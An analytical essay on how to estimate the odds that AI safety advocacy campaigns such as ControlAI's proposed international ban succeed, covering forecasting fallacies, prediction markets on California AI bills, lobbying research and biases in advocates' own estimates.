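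The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the 30%. With a 68% chance of passing each barrier, the overall chance is 10%. If $500 million a year removed two barriers completely, by guaranteeing future funding and making the issue prominent, the overall chance would rise to 21%. The money would have to remove a third barrier to raise it above 30%.

Even if both estimates are right, the first $50 million is the best value. It buys up to 10 percentage points, while the next $450 million buys another 20, or about 2 points per $50 million.

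### Why more steps can make the answer too low

The worry about adding barriers matches what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example in *Multiple stage fallacy* is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages, from early scrutiny to the party convention, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

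Yudkowsky accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people. But he argues that anyone who had watched Trump win four unlikely stages should have revised their whole view of the race and given him much better than even odds at the next stage. Even people who know they should revise their view this way find it hard to do when they are only imagining the successes.

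He describes two other mistakes. Forecasters forget that a campaign may reach its goal by a route that skips some of the listed stages. They also prefer moderate numbers because 95% sounds overconfident. Each new stage therefore lowers the product, whether or not it adds a real obstacle. For example, a forecaster might give a 50% chance that extinction risk becomes a top-ten issue for American voters. If asked instead about three steps (news coverage grows, voters start to worry, and the worry lasts until an election), the same person might say 70% for each, which gives a product of 34%. Each answer would have to be about 79% to match the original 50%.

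Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky had called one of his estimates an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. He replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, saw only one realistic route to revival, and had wanted the answer to be high. He conceded that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough. He also later corrected his first version, in which the chance of failing for unspecified "other" reasons added up to 75%. But he thought listing the steps helps people notice obstacles and works fairly well for estimating conversion rates.

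Conversion rates are a favourable example for Kaufman because people can measure each step. ControlAI can multiply the share of lawmakers who agree to meet by the share who then sign, since it has counted both. But nobody has measured how often a top-ten issue produces a worldwide ban on a technology. For that step, multiplying probabilities helps organise guesses but doesn't make them more accurate.

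Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the opposite error in 1974, in a passage that Farnam Street reproduces. They report that people start from the chance of a single step and do not lower it enough, so they tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning, because people who judge the whole outcome at once tend to guess too high, while people who multiply many moderate guesses can end up too low. The ControlAI author tried both methods, and his estimate fell when he considered the steps, as Tversky and Kahneman would predict. His final number lies between the two results, and nobody can tell whether he adjusted it enough.

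### Why more routes can make it too high

A forecaster can also inflate an estimate by listing many ways to succeed, an error described in the online essay *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*. According to support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people judge the description of an event more than the event itself, and a description that lists specific possibilities brings more supporting reasons to mind. The same forecaster may therefore give "an international ban" a lower chance than "a ban through a deal between Washington and Beijing, a coalition of smaller powers, or an emergency treaty after a disaster", although the shorter description covers all of those and more.

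The arithmetic can make this worse. If a ban had five independent routes with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

But every route depends on governments becoming seriously alarmed. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10%.

One reader of ControlAI's post asked whether the efforts of different organisations were roughly independent, so that their chances would compound. They aren't, because the organisations lobby the same Congress and need the same Chinese government to agree. If five groups each had an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 41%. A funder who supports all five should expect much less than that.

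A ban could pass ControlAI's last barrier either with China's cooperation or by deterring China. ControlAI also thinks that two or three highly motivated middle powers could do a lot to bring a ban about. Another reader, who admired ControlAI's work in Britain, considered this very unlikely and thought that the United States had to lead. If that reader is right, the middle-power route makes the barrier look easier to pass but adds almost nothing to the real chance of a ban.

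### How connected steps change the result

Steps are correlated if success at one changes the chance of success at another. A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose governments are equally likely to be receptive or resistant to a ban, and nobody knows which. If they are receptive, the campaign has a 90% chance at each of the six barriers. If they are resistant, it has a 46% chance at each. The average chance at each barrier is 68%, and multiplying six of those averages gives 10%. That is the wrong answer. The correct calculation treats the two cases separately:

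½ × 0.90⁶ + ½ × 0.46⁶ = 27%.

The chance is almost three times as high because the successes occur together. Passing a barrier is evidence that governments are receptive, so the chance of passing each barrier rises from 68% at the first to 75% at the second and 89% at the sixth. Multiplying these probabilities also gives 27%. Silver did not adjust his forecast in this way.

Success at one step can also make later steps harder. A reader of ControlAI's post argued that early warnings about AI had led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that governments that came to see AI as extremely powerful would race to build it. In that case, making the issue prominent would reduce the chance that the major powers agree to a ban. If it cut the chance of passing the last barrier from 68% to 34%, the overall chance of success would fall from 10% to 5%.

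The paper's reply was that entrepreneurs and AI researchers had just kept doing their usual jobs, whereas democracies spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution once those people understand the risk. Neither side had much evidence. The reader relied on a few company founders, and no government has yet faced the choice the paper describes. The two sides disagree about whether two barriers are positively or negatively correlated, which affects the result more than small changes to any single barrier.

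### From a probability to a donation

Some donors go a step further and multiply the chance of a policy by its benefits. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Michael Dickens compares technical research on AI safety with policy work, which he defines as increasing the probability that policies or regulations will reduce existential risk. A model based on that definition has three parts:

reduction in risk = (chance of the policy with the group − chance without it) × fall in risk if governments adopt the policy.

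Dividing the cost by the result gives the price of each percentage point of risk, which a donor can compare across groups.

ControlAI's estimate is one input. Another is the fall in risk, for which *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites tentative estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. According to the essay, he put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carried on roughly as it was, and about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. The remaining inputs below are illustrative.

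| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a ban with ControlAI | 10% | ControlAI's estimate |
| Chance of a ban without ControlAI | 5% | Assumption |
| Fall in takeover risk after a ban | 38 points | Greenblatt's 45% minus 7% |
| Reduction in risk | 0.05 × 38 = 1.9 points | Calculation |
| Cost | $200 million | Four years at $50 million |
| Cost per point of risk | About $105 million | $200 million ÷ 1.9 |

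The campaign would be very cheap by the usual standards of public policy. The economist Charles Jones uses the US government's usual value of a statistical life, $10 million (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or about $34 trillion for the US population. A takeover might not kill everyone, but the benefits would exceed the campaign's cost even if the model were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

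The margin is so large that nearly any campaign against extinction would pass, which makes the model a poor guide to whether a particular campaign is good. The value of a statistical life also measures what people would pay for safety, and donors may have cheaper ways to save lives. Charities that GiveWell recommends, for example, save a life for roughly $5,000. A donor who has already decided to reduce AI risk can leave the value of life out of the comparison, because it is the same for every group. That donor can instead compare the cost per point of risk reduced, but this figure depends heavily on the model's weakest inputs.

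The weakest estimate is the chance of a ban without ControlAI. Others are working towards a ban, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who planned to brief other senators on the dangers of AI, according to Axios. If the chance without ControlAI were 9%, the group would add only one percentage point to the chance of a ban, and reducing takeover risk by a point would cost about $526 million. A smaller campaign could then look better. If $4 million raised the chance of a transparency law by 20 points, and the law cut takeover risk by a tenth of a point, the cost would be $200 million per point of takeover risk, which is worse than $105 million but better than $526 million.

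Greenblatt has since lowered his estimate of how much political will would reduce the risk, which makes the ban look less cost-effective. His estimate was also for a slowdown under international supervision, which is not quite the same as a ban. And the model includes no harm from a failed campaign. If the campaign had a 20% chance of provoking a race that added 10 percentage points to takeover risk, the expected harm of 2 points would cancel the benefit.

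### Betting on AI laws

Forecasts of individual laws are easier to check. On a prediction market, people trade contracts on events such as whether a bill will pass. As Conduit Street's *When Is a Bet Not a Bet?* (2026) explains, a winning contract generally pays $1 and a losing one pays nothing. Someone who thinks a bill has a 40% chance expects to profit by buying at 30 cents, and such purchases push the price up. A price of 30 cents therefore suggests a chance of about 30%, provided enough informed people are trading. Polymarket uses real money, while Manifold mostly uses play money. Metaculus combines probabilities its users submit, without any trading. Organisers of expert panels also collect probabilities directly, but from people they have chosen for their knowledge.

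SB-1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, attracted the most forecasts. In *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, a forum discussion from before the decision, someone asked why the market put a veto at about 50% when governors veto only about 15% of bills. One participant put the chance at 80%, arguing that Newsom had national ambitions and would not want to offend large technology companies or Nancy Pelosi. This participant also thought the normal veto rate was a poor guide because it was so unusual for Pelosi to attack a California Democrat's bill. Another participant estimated 60% and admitted that his bets on a veto were largely an emotional hedge, so that he would at least win something if the bill failed. Such bets move the market price away from what traders believe.

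By about 20 September, traders in Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the chance of a veto at 77%, of Newsom signing the bill at 17%, and of it becoming law without his signature at 6%. Traders in a separate Manifold market put the bill's chance of becoming law at 26%. Newsom vetoed it nine days later.

The final forecasts are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than the earlier ones, even though they look more impressive. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) had 118 forecasters and closed at 1%. On Polymarket, where 519 traders had bet on the bill, the last trades priced "yes" at a tenth of a cent, according to Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*. Both questions stayed open until 30 September, so these forecasts probably came after the veto. Over the whole period, the Metaculus community earned a baseline score of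 19.9, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

There is much less forecasting data on SB-53, which Newsom signed a year later. The closest market is Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, which any new law focused on AI safety could have satisfied. Its probability was 51% in January with ten traders, 47% in June and 52% in September. It hardly moved even though the legislature had passed SB-53 by mid-September, which suggests few people were paying attention. The September figure may also be out of date, because a copy of the page from two weeks after the signing still shows 52%. A related market on a New York AI safety bill rose from 24% in June to 63% in September, and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December.

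#### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For a single event, it is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong result scores 1.

| Forecast | Chance of a law | Outcome | Brier score |
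|---|---|---|---|
| SB-1047, from the usual 15% veto rate | 85% | No law | 0.72 |
| SB-1047, market price during the forum discussion | About 50% | No law | 0.25 |
| SB-1047, participant who expected a veto at 60% | 40% | No law | 0.16 |
| SB-1047, Manifold, about 20 September 2024 | 26% | No law | 0.07 |
| SB-1047, participant who expected a veto at 80% | 20% | No law | 0.04 |
| California AI safety law, Manifold, June 2025 | 47% | Law | 0.28 |
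| California AI safety law, Manifold, September 2025 | 52% | Law | 0.23 |
| New York AI safety law, Manifold, June 2025 | 24% | Law | 0.58 |
| New York AI safety law, Manifold, September 2025 | 63% | Law | 0.14 |

The New York scores are calculated as if the question were about a bill becoming law in 2025, although its title is only about whether there would "be" one.

Three laws are far too few to judge anyone's forecasting skill. A forecast based on the 15% veto rate did terribly on SB-1047, but for SB-53 it would have given an 85% chance of a signature and earned an excellent score of 0.02. AI bills alone may be a better reference class for bills on the governor's desk. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) counted 11 that reached Newsom in 2025, and he signed eight (73%). The odds are much lower for bills earlier in the process. The legislature considered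 48 AI bills that year, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025), and only 17% became law.

Confident predictions by individuals can also fail quickly. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a commenter on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* predicted that powerful opponents would get the next bill vetoed too. Newsom signed that bill a year later.

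#### Federal law and the wording of questions

Almost no forecasts of federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state AI laws, can be scored for accuracy. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* attracted 61 traders and resolved "no", but its final page does not show what they expected beforehand. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* stood at 50%, no better than a coin toss, and had only one trader.

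A forecast can depend as much on the question's wording as on the politics. The rules of the SB-53 market exclude a law that makes federal money conditional on a state's AI policy, unless it expressly overrides state law. Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* (2025) counts such a condition if it affects more than $10 billion for a majority of states. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by Jan* (2025) counts even a narrow clause that protects developers in a few circumstances. Congress could therefore pass one law that resolves some of these markets to yes but not others, so an advocate who quotes "the chance of pre-emption" needs to say which version they mean.

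Betting with real money does not make a forecast more reliable if very little is bet. Around May 2026, Orrery's *The market moved* showed a Polymarket price of 23 cents for a US AI safety bill becoming law before 2027, down 7 cents in a day. Total trading on the question was $151.51, so one person with a modest sum could have caused the entire drop.

#### What a price leaves out

Even an accurate price gives only the chance that a law will pass, not how much the advocates contributed. For example, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists a Senate vote of 37 to 0 on an earlier, narrower version of the bill. With support that broad, advocates could have won over several senators without changing the outcome.

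Conditional markets come closer to measuring that contribution. On Manifold, traders put the chance that at least two AI organisations would shift operations out of California if SB-1047 passed at 12%. Someone could likewise run two markets on whether Congress will pass an AI law, one conditional on a certain advocacy group raising $10 million and the other on it not doing so. The organisers would cancel the bets in the market whose condition wasn't met. The gap between the two prices would still probably exaggerate the group's influence, because donors are more likely to give $10 million when a law already looks likely.

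## What makes these estimates too high?

Most published estimates of advocates' chances come from the advocates themselves, often in requests for money. For example, ControlAI's estimate of a 10% chance of a ban appeared in an appeal for $50 million a year. Some groups may exaggerate to impress donors, but even an honest fundraiser's estimate can be too high. Someone who thinks a campaign has a 1% chance of success will probably take another job, while someone who thinks it has a 10% chance may start an organisation. The people who ask for money are therefore likely to be more optimistic than others with the same information.

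Donors can make overestimates worse by choosing between groups. Suppose five groups each have a 4% chance of getting a law passed, and their honest guesses are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 9%. The guesses are right on average, but a donor who funds the most confident group will think it has a 9% chance when it has a 4% chance. Economists who study auctions call this the winner's curse.

Advocates have a clear incentive to overstate their odds when raising money, but the size of the error is unclear because nobody seems to have compared AI safety groups' fundraising forecasts with their results. Some advocates have been frank about poor odds. In a discussion of a post urging donors to fund groups like the Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe wrote that he had not been especially optimistic about Congress passing the Center's bill immediately. Advocates also know things that outsiders don't, such as how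 their meetings went. A sensible donor could get the counts of emails, meetings and signatures from the group, and the overall odds from someone who doesn't need the funding.

### Politeness in meetings

Politicians have to be pleasant to many people they will never help. An official who nods during a briefing may agree with it, or may just want the meeting to end on time. In the small experiment by Camp and colleagues, the veteran had almost perfect access to his legislators but no visible effect on them.

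In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie expects half an hour with a minister's busy chief of staff to achieve "almost nothing", because deep canvassing has only small effects. He concludes that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people.

Officials sometimes seem to accept a claim that they have not heard. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The submission referred to "unacceptable risks" but named none, because the drafters feared that officials would dismiss all of it if it did. Segerie's think tank declined to sign. If an official welcomes such a submission, an advocate who counts this as agreement that superintelligence could cause human extinction will overestimate support.

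In the online discussion of ControlAI's appeal, one commenter argued that friendly meetings with politicians should make people more pessimistic about the rest of the political process. The commenter was replying to someone who had talked to a couple of state-level politicians and found them saner than expected. If politicians are more sensible than one believed, but the system as a whole works as badly as one already thought, then the process that turns conversations into policy must be worse.

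Suppose, for example, that an observer thinks governments act on 2% of serious warnings and politicians privately accept 20% of them. One accepted warning in ten then leads to action. If friendly meetings convince the observer that politicians accept 60%, the overall rate is still 2%, so only one accepted warning in 30 leads to action. The commenter suggested that politicians may be good at giving reassurances they don't act on, and may be equally reassuring to people with the opposite views.

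The argument works only if the 2% is well established. If it comes from many cases in which politicians understood the problem and did nothing, good meetings are no reason to raise it. ControlAI's staff say that AI is different because most of the lawmakers they met had never heard anyone explain the extinction risk. Past inaction may reflect ignorance, in which case lawmakers' sensible reactions to the explanation would be evidence about the future. Even so, advocates should not forecast a law from a run of friendly meetings alone.

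### Lobbying people who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who are already on their side. Bauer, Pool and Dexter's 1963 study of American trade policy found that lobbyists concentrated on strong supporters, whose views they least needed to change. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) cites later, more systematic research with the same result. Lobbyists generally avoid their opponents and seldom approach the undecided. Interest groups also give the most campaign money to legislators who already agree with them.

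Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbyists mainly help their allies do more, rather than change minds or buy votes. A legislator cares about many issues but has too little time and staff to work on all of them. If a group supplies research, draft text and information about how colleagues will vote, the legislator can take up an issue they would otherwise have neglected. The theory explains why legislators welcome think tanks and public interest groups that, like many AI safety groups, have no campaign money and few members to mobilise.

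An advocate who meets mostly allies will see a high rate of support, even if the meetings changed nobody's mind. Nobody has measured how much this inflates AI safety groups' success rates. ControlAI wrote to all British lawmakers, but only about 9% had a meeting, and they selected themselves by replying. Most of those García Martínez briefed knew little about AI, so few are likely to have had settled views on extinction, but they may have already distrusted large technology companies and been easy to convince. Green-Lowe advises advocates to look for existing views they can appeal to, for example by telling Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of those companies, about mandatory audits.

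Advocates can still influence policy by helping legislators who already agree with them. Alex Sobel had already signed ControlAI's statement when he proposed the amendment it had helped draft. If he would not have proposed one otherwise, ControlAI changed what happened in Parliament without changing his mind at that stage. A legislator's prior sympathy is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that advocates persuaded him than to doubt that they had influence. The theory describes experienced lobbyists working with legislators whose positions they know, so it may fit less well when an issue is new and few legislators have taken a side.

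### Missing failures and shared successes

These estimates can be too high because people are more likely to write about successes than failures. A volunteer who emails 50 offices and gets no reply has little to write about, while one who gets ten meetings may publish an account that others use to estimate their own chances. This kind of selection has a large effect among researchers. In 2014, Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits traced 221 social science experiments, including unpublished ones, which they could find because all had gone through the same survey programme. Experiments with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those that found nothing, mainly because researchers rarely wrote up experiments that found nothing.

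Political campaigns have the same incentive to keep quiet about their failures. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) avoids this bias by using a complete archive of campaigns' own advertising experiments, including those never publicised. AI safety outreach has no equivalent archive. Some advocates do publish their failures, as Green-Lowe did when the Center for AI Policy ran out of money, but nobody knows how many other attempts failed.

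Successes, by contrast, often appear several times because more than one group claims them. 80,000 Hours describes how the attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated OpenAI's plan to change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. One advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, helped organise a coalition letter, and another, Encode AI, filed a legal brief. Both briefed the attorneys general, who eventually imposed several safeguards. Each group can reasonably list this as an achievement, but it is one outcome, and the attorneys general might have imposed similar conditions without either group.

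Shared credit and silence about failures can together greatly inflate a success rate. Suppose ten campaigns each involve five groups, and two campaigns succeed. All ten groups in the successful campaigns announce a victory, while only ten of the 40 groups in the others mention a defeat. Someone who counts announcements would calculate a success rate of 50%, although only 20% of the campaigns succeeded. Counting campaigns instead avoids this error, as long as the list of campaigns was made before anyone knew the results.

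Segerie has noticed a similar problem with claims about access. Senior people have often told him that an institution was "already covered", and then he found that one person had given one talk there in 2023.

### The planning fallacy and overconfidence

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to forecast a project from its plan and ignore how long similar projects took. In the best-known test, from 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted an average of 34 days, and 49 days in the worst case. They took 56 days on average, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

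There seems to be no such test among AI safety advocates, but their plans could easily contain the error. ControlAI's $50 million budget would pay for about 18 advocates for Congress and six for state legislatures, as well as staff in several other countries. The Center for AI Policy spent all of 2024 hiring a team of ten. Green-Lowe blames the slow hiring on a small and uncertain budget, and says that professional recruiters would speed it up for a fee of about a fifth of each new employee's salary. That may well be true, but someone would still have to train and manage the new staff.

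Green-Lowe was more careful about the timing of laws. In May 2025 he estimated that a bill with massive support could lead to effective rules by October 2027, after time for Congress to pass it, an agency to hire staff and write the rules, and companies to adapt. He called this optimistic and thought 2030 was more likely, because advocates would first need about three years to build that support. Listing the delays is a good precaution, although the students' worst-case estimates were also too low. Comparing a campaign with past ones is a better precaution. On 58 of Baumgartner's 98 issues, policy remained unchanged after about four years.

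Overconfidence, which means giving probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, is a different error from expecting good news. In his 2005 book on expert political judgement, Philip Tetlock analysed forecasts that 284 experts made over about two decades. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. If an advocate is 95% sure that a bill will pass, these results are a reason to lower the estimate. They are not a reason to lower ControlAI's 10%, because overconfidence can make low probabilities too low.

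Forecasts of persuasion give better evidence of optimism. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how well seven messages would encourage American Republicans and Democrats to wear masks. All three groups overestimated the effects, more so for Democrats, on whom the messages had no clear effect. Still, the forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners did better than the laypeople.

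### Can professionals tell which message will persuade?

Advocates who expect to succeed usually also assume that they can pick a good argument. Green-Lowe cites established organisations' spending on lobbying as evidence that political campaigns help, reasoning that sophisticated professionals would not waste the money. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested one skill that clients pay such professionals for, and found them poor at it.

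The researchers collected 172 short messages on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt, from sources including advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. They randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages about three of the issues or no messages, then asked for their opinions. They measured each message's effect by comparing the groups' answers. Next, 1,524 people who worked in politics made 22,763 predictions about those effects, and 21,247 laypeople made 63,442.

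Both the professionals and the laypeople did barely better than chance. Laypeople overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers allowed for this, the professionals were not meaningfully better. Neither experience nor expertise on the issue helped. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 65% of the professionals had worked in politics for more than ten years and 91% had helped to develop messages. About 72% were Democrats, so the results are weaker evidence about Republican professionals.

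The professionals were poor at telling good messages from bad ones, which can make a plan too optimistic even though they did not overestimate how easy the public was to persuade. Suppose one message would win over 3% of an audience and another 1%, and the plan assumes that the campaign will use the better one. If its staff choose no better than chance, they should expect to win over 2%.

The study concerned voters reading a few sentences, not lawmakers in a meeting. An advocate in a meeting can watch for confusion and answer objections, and ControlAI says it improves its briefing every week in response to feedback. But polite lawmakers give misleading feedback, so its staff could easily keep a weak argument because people nodded at it. In Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), Kalla recommends that campaigns test messages with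 survey experiments. ControlAI could similarly choose between two versions of its briefing at random and compare how many lawmakers sign after each, though with a few hundred meetings it would detect only large differences.

### When signatures become the target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. A lawmaker's signature is evidence of influence when an advocate is only trying to persuade. But an advocate whose job depends on the number of signatures has a reason to seek out the lawmakers who sign most easily, such as those with no ministerial ambitions, and to spend less time on the few who control legislation. The number of signatures can then rise while influence stays the same.

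ControlAI organises its work around numbers. It breaks distant goals into countable steps, much as a company tracks customers from first contact to sale, so that even a recent graduate can try to raise one of the numbers. It also claims that clear numbers prevent staff from fooling themselves about their progress. They do prevent some self-deception, such as treating a pleasant meeting as a success, but staff can still overestimate what a signature is worth.

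When a reader asked ControlAI how it avoids this problem, it replied that signatures are still very valuable and that it has changed its goals before to better match what it cares about. It has also added public declarations as a harder goal. ControlAI considers it a failure if staff spend time promoting other concerns, such as job losses or autonomous weapons.

That keeps the staff on the subject, but it doesn't prevent them from choosing lawmakers who are easy to sign up. A useful check would be to compare early and late signatories over the same amount of time after signing. If those who signed in 2026 are much less likely to speak in debates or sponsor amendments than those who signed in 2025, each new signature is worth less than the earlier ones.

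Message counts can also overstate public support. ControlAI reports that its supporters have sent more than 200,000 messages to lawmakers, but these came from about 30,000 people, who sent nearly seven each on average. The number of people is more useful to a legislator who wants to know how many voters care about AI.

### Leaving out the harm

An estimate of the chance of success counts a failure that makes things worse the same as one that changes nothing. 80,000 Hours warns that even one badly run meeting might cause other groups to lose access or credibility, because lawmakers and their staff have little time.

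Partisan opposition could do more damage. One commenter on Green-Lowe's post argued that AI safety advocates had worked mainly with the Biden administration, and that its executive order on AI then turned Republicans against a subject that had been fairly neutral. Another thought this opposition was weak, citing Republican support for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Green-Lowe attributed most of the opposition to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject Biden's policies. He said that the Republican staffers he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks but were waiting for the Trump administration's position. He agreed, however, that it had been careless to rely on an executive order that only one party supported.

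It is hard to know how Republicans would have reacted without the order. Members of both parties have backed bills in Congress on risk testing and whistleblowers, so the parties have not divided completely. But a partisan backlash could still offset much of what a campaign gains. Suppose a campaign adds 5 percentage points to its own bill's chance of passing, but has a 20% chance of turning one party against the subject and so halving another safety bill's chance from 40% to 20%. The expected loss on the other bill is 4 points, which nearly cancels the gain if the two bills are equally useful.

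The most serious worry is a race between governments. One commenter on ControlAI's appeal said that politics had worked reasonably well for limiting nuclear weapons, and another replied that it had also worked very well for creating them. The second commenter added that "worth a shot" makes sense for a plan that can only help or do nothing, but not for one that could do great harm.

Among advocates, Green-Lowe replies that companies will oppose a serious bill whenever someone introduces one, so waiting would not avoid their opposition. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, so they would notice such a bill. He also thinks about four hours of training is enough to stop most advocates from sounding partisan. Segerie replies that AI policy is already partisan and the current rules are already flawed. A commenter who supported ControlAI's plan thought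 more publicity could do only limited harm, because many powerful people already know about AI's potential.

Another defender of the campaign believed that everyone will almost certainly die without a global ban, and had never seen a plausible plan for a ban that did not involve mass awareness. On this view, awareness is necessary for survival, so there is no need to weigh its particular good and bad effects. If the risk without a ban is close to 100%, a race can hardly increase it. But at Greenblatt's 45%, a race could increase the risk by as much as 55 percentage points, and that harm matters a great deal. The defence therefore persuades only people who are already almost certain of disaster. Green-Lowe's point about companies is more convincing, but it doesn't apply to partisan opposition or a race between governments, both of which depend partly on what advocates do.

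ControlAI says its estimate allows for growing opposition from AI companies, but it doesn't expect increasing its own budget to provoke much more. That may be optimistic, since Baumgartner and colleagues found that rich groups tend to attract rich opponents.

### Correcting a conversion rate for prior sympathy

ControlAI's British campaign gives enough data for a rough correction. About 160 lawmakers had a meeting and 48.5% of them signed, which makes about 78 signatures. Some would have signed anyway if ControlAI had simply emailed them the statement. The effect of the briefings is

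observed rate − (s × a + (1 − s) × b),

where s is the share of lawmakers who were already sympathetic, a is the share of sympathetic lawmakers who would have signed without a briefing, and b is the same share for everyone else.

There is some evidence for b. About 47 lawmakers signed by email or in some other way, which is about 3% of the roughly 1,540 who had no meeting. This figure is approximate because a few of the 47 did have a meeting but had agreed to sign before it started. Nobody has measured a or s, so the table assumes that a is 70% and tries three values of s.

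| Already sympathetic | Would have signed anyway | Effect of the briefing | Signatures due to briefings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 32 points | 51 of 78 |
| 40% | 30% | 19 points | 30 of 78 |
| 60% | 43% | 5 points | 8 of 78 |

The same conversion rate could occur whether the briefings were very effective or almost useless. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because most of the lawmakers knew little about AI and ControlAI's 48.5% already excludes those who agreed before the meeting.

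Prior sympathy also affects forecasts for the next group of lawmakers, but in a less obvious way. Take the middle row, and suppose that 80% of the sympathetic lawmakers signed after their briefing. About 27.5% of the others must then have signed to produce the overall rate of 48.5%. If only 10% of the next group are sympathetic, the expected conversion rate is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 27.5% = 33%.

Briefings would persuade more of the next group than of the first, adding 23 points to the share who sign, compared with 19, because only about 10% of the next group would have signed without one. An adviser who promised 48.5% would still seem to be doing badly, because this less sympathetic group would produce fewer signatures overall. The 23-point estimate assumes that its members are as open to argument as the unsympathetic lawmakers who agreed to the first meetings. They may well be less open, since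 they did not reply to the earlier emails.

ControlAI could replace the main assumption with a measurement. It could randomly choose half of the lawmakers who have accepted a meeting, email them the statement a week beforehand, and ask them to sign. The share who sign before the briefing would show how many signatures the email alone can win.

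## What makes these estimates too low?

Although advocates who raise money may be too hopeful, other people in AI safety may be too pessimistic. In a December 2023 comment on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, the account of Akash's meetings in Congress, a user called trevor predicted that the community would overestimate how hard it is to reach policymakers. The user's reasoning was about charisma, the ability to win attention and agreement through manner and expression.

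According to trevor, the community already knew that awkward people do badly in politics and had allowed for that. Its more sociable members might be at the 80th or 90th percentile for social skills, but policy work, like the top jobs in large companies, favours extreme charisma. Succeeding in it might take someone at the 99th percentile or above, with a sense of humour close to a professional comedian's.

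Another participant could not see how it followed that the community overestimates the difficulty. The work could be easier than the community thinks if outreach needed little charisma, or if the people doing it had more charisma than the people making the estimates. But trevor had said that outreach needs more charisma than the community has, which sounds like a reason to expect worse results. The participant asked whether trevor had meant "underestimating the difficulty".

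In reply, trevor added that the community sees its sociable members struggle to find influential policymakers and concludes that the odds of success are "something like ~30% or any other number". In this example, the real odds would be about 40%, because people at the 99th percentile would do better and the community "might be able to procure those people".

### From 30% to 40%

Written out in full, the argument is:

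1. The people now doing outreach are at about the 90th percentile of charisma.
2. The community bases its estimate of 30% on how they are doing.
3. People at the 99th percentile would do much better.
4. The community can recruit enough of them to make a difference.
5. Its estimate does not already allow for such recruits.

The real chance is therefore higher than 30%. The original comment left out recruitment, which explains the other participant's confusion.

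Suppose the 30% is the share of attempts that succeed, such as meetings that lead to public support. If people who succeed 60% of the time replaced a third of the advocates, the overall rate would be

⅔ × 30% + ⅓ × 60% = 40%.

The gain equals the share of advocates replaced multiplied by the difference in success rates. A smaller effect of charisma therefore requires more recruits.

| Success rate of the recruits | Share of advocates they must replace to reach 40% |
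|---|---|
| 90% | One-sixth |
| 60% | One-third |
| 45% | Two-thirds |
| 40% | All of them |
| 35% | Impossible |

If charisma has no effect, or if nobody can find the recruits, the rate stays at 30%. This arithmetic works for many separate meetings but not for a single national campaign, where one persuasive person might decide the outcome or have no effect on it.

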